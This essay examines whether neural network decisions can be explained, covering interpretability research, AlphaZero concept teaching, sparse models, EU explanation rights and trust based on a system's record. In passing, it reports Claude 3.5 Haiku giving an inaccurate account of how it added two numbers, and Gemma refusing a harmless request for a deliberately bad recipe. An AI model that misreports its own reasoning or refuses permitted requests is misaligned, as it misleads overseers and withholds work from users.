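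If every arithmetic step is relevant, then any large language model is essentially opaque to people, since nobody could follow all the steps behind even one token. But so is a program that averages a trillion prices, although anyone who knows what an average is understands what it did. Even if nobody can know every part of a process, it doesn't follow that nobody can understand the result, unless every part is relevant to the question someone is asking. The definition doesn't specify which parts are relevant.

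San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees and ties it to how scientists build and use models. The idea of degrees fits neural networks better than a strict division between opaque and transparent, since a researcher might understand one circuit well and another hardly at all.

### The demand for complete accuracy

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that some decisions made by advanced AI will have no explanation that is both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. He also argues that no human will completely understand the accurate explanations of those decisions.

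His main example is a network that considers 100 facts about a mortgage applicant. An explanation that lists all the facts and weights would be useless. He argues that one that names only the top one or two would be inaccurate, because the rest also contributed and the decision could have been different without them. But we can test whether it would have been different. The loan network worked by hand refuses every applicant with no income, whatever their debt. "Refused because you have no income" omits half of the inputs and all of the arithmetic, but it is true for every such applicant. We can't tell from the number of inputs whether a network with 100 of them has reasons like this for its decisions.

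Yampolskiy supports the claim with the counting argument, which shows that some functions have no short description but not that an AI system must compute such a function. He anticipates part of this reply, saying that a system could limit itself to decisions it can explain but would then sometimes have to pass over the best one. That may well be true for some tasks. For example, comparing handwritten digits with average images is easy to explain, but it was about 15 percentage points less accurate than a trained network. The loss in performance has to be measured for each task, though, and it could be zero for some.

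Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to which some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given formal system. If decisions correspond to such statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this correspondence need not preserve what the decisions mean. A more basic problem is that "This network refuses this applicant" is a statement about a calculation that ends after a known number of steps, and the printout of those steps proves it. Gödel's theorem might matter to whether a decision was right, but it can't make a finished calculation impossible to account for.

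Yampolskiy's argument about human ability is more plausible. People have limited memory and attention, so some true explanations could be too long or complex for them to follow, however carefully an AI system presented them. He suggests that a concept might require an IQ above 250, higher than anyone has scored, but IQ compares people with one another and doesn't measure the difficulty of concepts. His chess example also suggests that a decision can be easier to understand than to reach. A computer can explain why it sacrificed a queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12. It may have examined millions of positions to find the move, but if the opponent has few possible replies, a good player can follow the explanation in minutes.

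### Solutions that happen to work

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, attributes the difficulty to the kind of computation that training finds. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its result faster than by running it step by step. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2025), he looks for such processes in systems much simpler than neural networks.

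In one of Wolfram's experiments, each cell of a grid follows one of two simple rules for turning black or white. The aim is to make a pattern that starts from a single cell last exactly 50 steps. A program changes the rule of one random cell at a time and keeps any change that doesn't make the result worse. It succeeds, with a different arrangement of rules on each run, and most of the arrangements have no visible mechanism. Putting the second rule in one well-chosen cell also works, but the random search normally misses this simple solution. Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated behaviour that happens to give the right results, and that we can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of a machine learning system, though shortcuts will exist in limited areas.

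Another of his examples shows that even a very short description may not help anyone understand. It uses a single rule that assigns one of three outcomes to each of 27 situations. Writing the rule down takes about 43 bits, much less than this sentence takes. The rule produces a pattern that dies out after exactly 40 steps, and nobody could tell why it is 40 by reading the rule.

These grids are very different from a trained network. Lasting exactly 50 steps is an arbitrary goal, and nothing in a search for it favors parts that are useful for anything else. A network that recognizes animals in millions of photographs can reuse an eye detector, which may be why researchers have found such detectors. Looking complicated is also weak evidence of irreducibility. Burrell's 25 pictures had no visible pattern either, but Pearce and colleagues later found recognizable strokes in a different kind of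 digit network by combining its weights.

Wolfram's pockets of regularity, the parts of a network's behavior that can be described simply, matter more than his conclusion suggests. Someone asking about one loan decision or diagnosis doesn't need an explanation of everything the network does. A pocket that covers similar cases would be enough, though his experiments don't show how common such pockets are in trained networks.

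### The argument from expert systems

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* claims that people can't explain the abilities of large language models that would be most interesting to explain. It argues by contradiction. If people could fully explain a large language model, some set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as "if-then" rules. But expert systems have turned out to be much weaker than language models. The paper concludes that no such set of rules exists, and that the abilities expert systems lacked must be the ones that rules can't capture.

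This argument wrongly generalizes from the expert systems people built to all possible sets of rules. The 1980s programs contained only what specialists could put into words and engineers had time to enter. If researchers extracted a complete set of rules from a language model, the result would be an expert system as capable as the model, even though earlier ones failed. Those failures show that writing the rules first is a poor way to build a capable system, as the hand-designed digit networks also suggested, but they don't show that rules can't describe a system after it has been trained.

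The paper replies with the "representation mismatch" mentioned earlier, which it illustrates with an ancient Chinese story about a butcher named Cook Ding. His best cut at any moment depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the force he applies and many other things, all of which depend on one another. Separate "if-then" rules may capture such quantities poorly, but a short equation can sometimes capture them. For example, the loan rule that income must exceed debt by more than a third covers every possible pair of amounts. A language model runs on a digital computer, which stores each weight in a fixed number of bits and follows definite rules, so rules that describe the model completely already exist. The only open question is whether people could read some version of those rules, and the argument assumes they couldn't.

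Even if people couldn't read a complete set of rules for a network, that wouldn't mean its valuable abilities are the unexplained ones. Adding two numbers is useful, and Lindsey and colleagues traced much of how Haiku does it. The paper itself accepts that interpretability research can give a local understanding of causes, which may be enough for someone asking about a particular decision.

### Why this and not that?

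In most of these arguments, an explanation must account for everything the network did. Everyday explanations are partial, and they usually give the reason one thing happened rather than another. Someone who asks why a train was late wants to know why it didn't arrive on time, so "a signal failed" is a good answer even though it leaves out the engine, the driver and almost everything else that got the train there.

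Which facts explain a decision depends on what the person compares it with. The loan network refuses an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4. If she asks why she was refused when her neighbour, with the same income and a debt of 3, got a loan, the answer is her debt. If she compares herself with her sister, who got a loan with the same debt and an income of 6, the answer is her income. Both answers are correct, and giving them doesn't require describing any neurons. Barceló and colleagues pose a mathematical version of her question when they ask how few inputs would have to change to reverse a decision.

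Contrastive explanations require so little that they exist for almost every decision under a random policy, even though the policy as a whole has no explanation. Suppose the lender with ten questions tossed a coin for each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers. Changing one answer would lead to a different coin toss, which would reverse the decision half the time. The chance that none of the ten possible changes would reverse it is 1 in 1,024, so the lender could truthfully give nearly every refused applicant a one-sentence explanation, such as "you would have been approved if you had answered question 4 differently".

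A contrastive explanation can therefore explain a decision even when the whole computation is inexplicable, but it can tell the applicant very little. She learns what would have worked for her, but not what changing the answer to question 4 would do for anyone else. A set of answers that settles the decision is much larger in such a policy, usually seven or eight of the ten. In the loan network, by contrast, more debt always lowers the score, so an applicant who learns that her debt counted against her learns something that applies to everyone.

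The contrast also has to use concepts that people have. Researchers can often reverse an image network's decision by changing many pixels by amounts too small to see. A list of those changes is a correct answer to "why a 4 and not a 9?" and is short enough to print, but it includes no loop, stroke or anything else a person would look for in a digit. Someone might eventually find a property that those pixels share and teach people to recognize it.

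Tracing can sometimes supply a better contrast. Haiku's preeclampsia features give a doctor a good answer to "why ask the pregnant patient about her vision and not her appetite?", although most of the model's computation remains unexplained. The trace for the man with swollen ankles provided no such answer. The model's decision about him might have no explanation a person could understand, but the trace shows only that nobody has found one yet.

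## Can people learn a network's concepts, or networks be built to use ours?

If a network's decisions depend on a pattern that nobody has a word for, people could try to learn the pattern. The best evidence that this can work comes from research on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from the program and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. Other researchers have tried to change the networks instead, so that they use concepts people can recognize or have few enough connections to follow.

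### Finding an idea nobody has named

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept lies behind the preference and corresponds to a direction in the activations of one layer. To find it, they looked for the list of numbers v with the smallest total size that satisfies

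v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a weaker one, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In practice the inequality needs some margin, because a list of zeros would satisfy it as written. Keeping the total size of the numbers in v small leaves most of them at zero, so v contains little beyond what separates the two lines. For something AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

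The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured concepts that the program had learned late. To check whether each concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. The teaching test eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

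To check for novelty, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately using directions from AlphaZero's games than using the same number from the human games, which removed another 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. This is an indirect measure of novelty, since a grandmaster might know an idea but seldom get the chance to use it.

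### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first chose moves without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody gave the players a name or description for any concept.

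| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper prints a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, but the counts give 9.)

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Given those counts and a net gain of 11 puzzles, it should be at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice 0.3, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

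The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The players may have learned only that the answers to these puzzles tend to be strange, and so stopped choosing natural moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think top players are less susceptible to it because they already search for unobvious ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts and then taken the same final test. The researchers made a similar comparison with the student network, but very few people play chess this well. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

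The results for one concept give more reason to believe that the learning was real. One player solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first, then two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, the player moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the player had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king just enough that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. After seeing the line, the player called AlphaZero's move clever and explained what the advanced pawn changed.

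In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn advance in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. The player seems to have learned to apply an idea that nobody can state, like the people who learned to classify curves but couldn't name the rule. That may be enough for a chess player who wants to find better moves, but not for a loan officer who has to tell an applicant why the bank refused.

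### Coining words for machine concepts

The chess study used puzzles instead of words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing new words for a network's concepts, because they worry that familiar labels hide differences between those concepts and ours. If researchers find a neuron that roughly tracks whether a text is positive and call it the "sentiment neuron", readers will assume it matches what people mean by sentiment. A new word avoids this assumption, and people can combine it with words they already know.

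Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in existing words may always be able to replace a new word, but they think this would be cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to repeat the description every time, and could not go on to form "houseboat". Some machine concepts need no new vocabulary, though. If Cammarata is right about neuron 4e:55, the words "V shape" are enough to describe its concept.

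A language model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. To add a word, the researchers create a new token and initially give it the numbers of an unrelated word. They put it into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and pair each request with one response that has the intended quality and one that lacks it. Training then adjusts only the new word's numbers to make the model favour the first kind of response, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

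To capture one of the model's own concepts, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma, a small open model from Google, score several of its own answers to each question. They then trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The gap is small, partly because Gemma rates most things a 4. But using the word did show something about how Gemma scores answers. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest.

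In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) went on to test whether a model can explain a new word. They trained words for seven qualities, including brevity and flattery. On average, putting one of these words in a request moved Gemma 92 percent of the way from its usual answers to the training examples. They then questioned Gemma about each word, had a stronger model condense the replies into a description, and used the description in the request instead of the word. The descriptions moved Gemma 83 percent of the way.

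Single-word synonyms did much worse on average, but one worked surprisingly well. Gemma suggested "lack", among other synonyms, for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. An English speaker wouldn't expect "lack" to shorten answers, so a description can do well on the substitution test and still mean nothing to people.

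These experiments measured how the words affected models, not what people learned from them. People could already name most of the qualities. In one exception, the researchers trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers about two thirds of the time when the request used the new word, and 28 percent of the time when it contained five examples instead. But it still isn't clear what makes Gemini assign an answer a higher probability.

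### Physics without puzzles

Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects that computers will soon produce solutions physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. His comments appear in an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, and Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarizes the excerpt.

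Krenn thinks tools, possibly based on AI themselves, could help break such solutions into manageable chunks. This will help only if the solutions divide into pieces that each do a job someone can describe, and the same is true of breaking a large network into neurons.

Teaching by example may also be harder in physics. AlphaZero provides a strong move for any position, and chess players already train on puzzles. According to the excerpt, as reported by Newsroom America, science has no obvious equivalent, and scientists would probably be unsatisfied if they couldn't fully explain their methods to their peers. A physicist who had developed an intuition for good solutions, as the grandmasters may have done for good moves, would still have to explain the method in a paper.

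### Building human concepts in

Designers can also require a network to use human concepts from the start. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network scores a list of named concepts, and the final decision depends only on those scores. A bird classifier might score "yellow throat" and "hooked beak" before naming the species. If a user sees that the throat is not yellow, they can correct the score and get a new answer. But someone has to choose the concepts and usually label thousands of training examples with them.

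The scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose a lender's model must base its decision on a score from 0 to 1 for "steady job". Training might lead it to give steadily employed applicants 0.81 in one district and 0.84 in another, and might also lead the final step to treat the two scores differently. A person who checks the explanation would see "steady job: yes" for both. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept scores can encode such extra information, which researchers call leakage, and that the natural remedies don't fully work. Rounding each score to yes or no would remove the difference between 0.81 and 0.84, but it would also discard any real uncertainty about whether a job is steady, which can make the decisions less accurate.

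*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) lets an image network learn its own concepts but makes its decisions go through them. Sparse autoencoders are inserted into the network, and the later layers receive only the activations the autoencoders rebuild. Whatever the autoencoders miss therefore never reaches those layers, whereas in circuit tracing, whatever the dictionary misses still affects the model despite being absent from the explanation.

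FaCT also replaces the usual layers with B-cos layers. For any one image, these act like a fixed table of multipliers, so the score for each class is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one picture of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3 percent of the "school bus" score. When the network mistook a basketball picture for volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores.

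This lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by less than 3 percent compared with the same networks without the autoencoders. But people still have to work out what the learned concepts are, and an automatic labelling program named the concept for limbs "flexible". In one study, 38 volunteers rated the learned concepts far more interpretable than the original network's units. Those ratings are encouraging, but they don't measure understanding, and people can misjudge what concept explanations imply, as the railway experiment showed. The multipliers also change from image to image, so an exact breakdown for one picture doesn't show how a slightly different picture would score.

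*PiNets*, the networks that Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) describe in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, make the explanation the last step of the calculation:

prediction = a + the sum of πᵢ(x) × zᵢ.

The zᵢ are inputs that people understand, such as pixels or the entries on a form, and a is a constant. The network uses the whole input x to calculate a multiplier πᵢ(x) for each zᵢ. The loan network can be written in this form, with its coefficients for income and debt (3 and −4 for one applicant, 2 and −2 for the other) as the multipliers. The multipliers determine the score, but their values can be as hard to explain as any other output of a network. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that their design moves the black box into the multipliers.

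They also found that an explanation can be part of the calculation and still be useless. They trained networks to detect triangles in simple pictures. One version, in which the component that produces the multipliers was poorly suited to images, classified the pictures accurately, but its multipliers picked out the triangles hardly better than chance. Versions with a more suitable component located the triangles well, though they took about twice as long to train as ordinary networks.

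The better design also worked on satellite images of floods. The researchers gave a PiNet only the number of flooded and dry pixels in each training image, and its multipliers still marked 80 percent of the water. A similar network trained on hand-drawn maps marked 90 percent.

### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code without specifying any concepts. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A zero weight removes every path that would have run through it, and a neuron with few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons.

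The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The complete circuit is simple enough for a person to follow. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron or one of the numbers that a component reads or writes. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark the model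 writes.

A second circuit tracks lists inside other lists, which helps determine whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting an error that nobody knew about is much stronger evidence for the explanation than fitting answers the researchers had already seen.

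The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, then interpreted each by hand in about a day. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, unlike the weights of ordinary models. Interpretable weights would be useful even if, as Cammarata argues, ordinary neurons are already readable, because labels on neurons don't explain the connections between them.

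Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a given size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and that capable models may do some complex things in ways that have no simple description.

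They therefore also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one, training "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one, then used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. If bridges work for more complicated behaviour, researchers could train a sparse model on one important type of task, such as refusing requests, without replacing the whole model.

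### Does a readable model do as well?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations added afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that if an explanation matched a model in every case, people could use it instead of the model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some of the people it describes.

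Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age. Her best-known example is a replacement for COMPAS, the secret program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. On data from Florida, a model with three rules predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. The model predicts that a person will be rearrested if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or if the person has more than three previous offences. Anyone can see that these rules treat a 19-year-old man differently from a 19-year-old woman, and can object to it.

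She expects such models to be common because many models often fit the same data about equally well, and at least one is likely to be simple. She suggests that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. The first lender's network would fail this test because a one-line rule approves exactly the same applicants.

How often an interpretable model performs as well as an uninterpretable one depends on the task. Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest for decisions based on a modest number of recorded facts, including many in lending and criminal justice, and weaker for images. Comparing each digit with average images is easy to explain but was much less accurate than a trained network. FaCT loses much less accuracy, but it learns its concepts, which may need interpreting. Rudin has also helped design image networks that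 compare parts of a picture with learned examples. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say such networks, like concept bottleneck models, often give unfaithful explanations.

No fully readable model comes close to matching ordinary models on general language tasks. Each sparse circuit that Gao and colleagues explained selects between two possible continuations of a short piece of Python.

Teaching people a network's concepts has shown promise only in chess, with players who were already among the world's best. Schut and colleagues hope doctors could one day learn from diagnostic systems in a similar way. Medicine may suit the method better than physics, because radiologists already train on old scans whose diagnoses are known. But unlike a grandmaster, who can check an unfamiliar idea by playing it out on the board, a doctor can't try two treatments on the same patient and compare the results.

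## Can a decision be justified to people without being understood?

The lender's network refuses an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4. She might want to know why, to dispute the refusal, or to learn what she would have to change to get the loan. She might also want evidence that the network is fair and usually right. People often call all of these demands for an explanation, but meeting them requires very different amounts of insight into the network.

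The lender can tell the applicant how to change the outcome with almost no understanding of the network. It can run the network again with other amounts and report that the network would have approved her with a debt below 3.75 or an income above 5.33. With dozens of inputs, there would be many more changes to try, and some would be useless to her, such as being ten years older. The advice also stops being reliable if the lender retrains the network before she reapplies.

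To dispute the refusal, she first needs to see the figures the lender used. If her debt is 3 and someone typed 4, she can prove the mistake with a bank statement, and an employee with the power to correct it can run the network again and approve the loan. Understanding the network matters more if she accepts the figures but objects to how the network used them. Suppose a larger model also uses her postcode, and she suspects that the postcode stands in for her ethnicity. The lender can change the postcode and see whether the score changes. But if the model can also infer her neighbourhood from where she shops, that test will miss the problem.

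Evidence of fairness and accuracy comes from the results for many people, which is why Burrell recommended tests that don't require explaining why a decision was made. In lending, these tests are incomplete because a lender finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, unless it lends to some of them anyway.

Even when an applicant wants a reason, the lender can sometimes give one without understanding the network. "You would have been approved with a debt below 3.75" is a true contrastive explanation, and the lender can find it by trial and error. But if the applicant asks why a debt of 4 should count so heavily against someone with her income, the lender has to know what the network has learned about borrowers, or defend the rule on other grounds.

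### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

The customer, identified in the judgment as CK, relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated means and significantly affect them. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this wasn't enough. The company supplied nothing more, but the Vienna city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing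 the ruling, concluded that it had met its obligation.

CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the information she had received showed her credit standing as very good, even though the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford 10 euros a month. The company's explanation apparently didn't describe the calculation that had led to the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to each fact, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

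The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can give their side and contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. People must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the company can't use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse.

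These requirements can conflict in a deep network, because the explanation has to be faithful to what the company "actually applied", but making it concise means leaving things out. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could tell the applicant with a debt of 4 about the 3.75 threshold. This explanation is short and true, and the lender can find the threshold without interpreting any neurons.

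CK's case was probably easier than one involving a neural network. The expert's list, with its values for each fact and its ranges, suggests a table of points that anyone could follow once they saw it. The obstacle was secrecy. The CJEU ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. It also ruled against the Austrian law that had generally denied access in such cases.

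The judgment doesn't settle what a lender should do if its own engineers can't state the principles their model applies. Since complexity is no excuse, the lender might have to rely on what-if answers or switch to an interpretable model.

### What Article 86 adds, and when

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. It applies when an organization bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system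 rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body.

Article 86 mainly adds to the GDPR by covering decisions that aren't fully automated. Under the GDPR, a bank might try to avoid explaining its refusals by having an employee sign each one. The CJEU had already closed part of this gap for credit decisions in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to sign a contract.

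Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it might add little for someone like CK. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article's practical effect is likely to be limited for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

An explanation can cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision without describing the system's inner workings. Consumer groups want explanations to help people spot violations of the law. BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that they should reveal, for example, whether a human effectively supervised the system and whether it used biased data. A bank can answer the first question, and much of the second, without interpreting its model.

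In December 2026, Article 86 formally applies but probably helps very few people, because the right depends on a high-risk category whose rules don't yet apply. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and that year's amendments left the general date unchanged, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart by a privacy think tank. The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), doesn't alter Article 86 either. But it delays until 2 December 2027 both the rules that classify credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk and the main duties of the companies involved.

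A lawyer could argue that Article 86 already applies because it refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses. But under another provision, the Act covers high-risk systems that were in use before the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps its present model unchanged might therefore owe nobody an Article 86 explanation even in 2028. The GDPR right that CK used doesn't depend on any of these dates.

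### Trusting a system because it has a good record

People might have good grounds to accept a decision that nobody can explain. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people can justifiably believe the results of computer simulations whose steps nobody can follow, if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning it gives the right results most of the time.

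Several kinds of evidence can support a claim of reliability. Developers can check that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. Researchers can test whether the results hold up when the assumptions change and look at how similar methods have performed. Durán and Formanek also count the judgment of experts. Medicine has long relied on this kind of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works.

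Even in mathematics, people can check a proof without understanding it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that a proof of this conjecture about prime numbers had passed several independent checks by the day after its release. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second.

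A lender can't get a check this strong. A proof checker tests every step of one proof against fixed rules, while tests of a credit model cover many past applicants and give only a probability for the next one. Durán and Formanek also had simulations in mind, which scientists usually build from known equations. A credit model learned from examples has no such equations behind it, so the case for trusting it depends more on its record.

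A model's good record can also be less reassuring than it sounds to someone the model has refused. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, and 1,000 of them would fail to repay. A model refuses 900 of those 1,000, along with 450 of the 9,000 who would have repaid. It is right about 94.5 percent of applicants, but a third of its 1,350 refusals are mistakes.

The model's overall accuracy may not apply to her group, either. If 85 percent of applicants are employees and the rest are self-employed, the model could be right for 97 percent of the employees and only 80 percent of the self-employed, and its overall accuracy would still be about 94.5 percent. The lender can test the self-employed separately, but the applicant also belongs to many other groups, and few people share all of them with her. Knowing what the model relies on would help the lender decide which groups to test.

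Durán and Formanek could fairly reply that her problem is the model's error rate, and that a model she understood might be wrong just as often. A defendant can read the three rules in Rudin's model of rearrest and still not know whether its prediction about him is right. But knowing the rules gives him a chance to object, for instance if one of the offences on his record belongs to another man with the same name.

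A lender can justify using a model by showing that it is reliable, but that doesn't answer an applicant who says her case is an exception. To make that complaint, she needs to see the data the model used about her, and someone who can overrule the model has to listen. Even a very accurate model can't replace that person, because its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it was wrong about her.

### Do people explain themselves any better?

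A human loan officer might not give her a better explanation. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people tended to choose the rightmost pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have influenced the choice, almost everyone denied it.

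Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible cause, without directly observing the actual one. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake when it said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1.

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people apply a double standard when they demand transparency from algorithms, because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge explains a sentence by saying what she believed and what she wanted to achieve, and nobody asks for a record of her neural activity. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should be at roughly the same level.

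EU law treats automated and human decisions differently. CK could use the GDPR to ask about the logic of an automated score, but that provision would not have helped her if an employee had refused her on a hunch. The CJEU refers to the particular risks of automated processing, and scale is an obvious one. A faulty model can make the same mistake about everyone who applies, while a prejudiced loan officer harms only the customers of one branch.

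Another defence of the different standards is that an applicant can question a person. She can tell the officer about an inheritance that the form had no box for, and the officer can reconsider. She and the officer also mean much the same thing by "debt" and "steady job". If the officer says her debt was too high and then approves a neighbour with the same income and more debt, she can point this out and demand a better reason. When a separate program produces the explanations for a network, nothing ensures that the network's next decision will be consistent with them.

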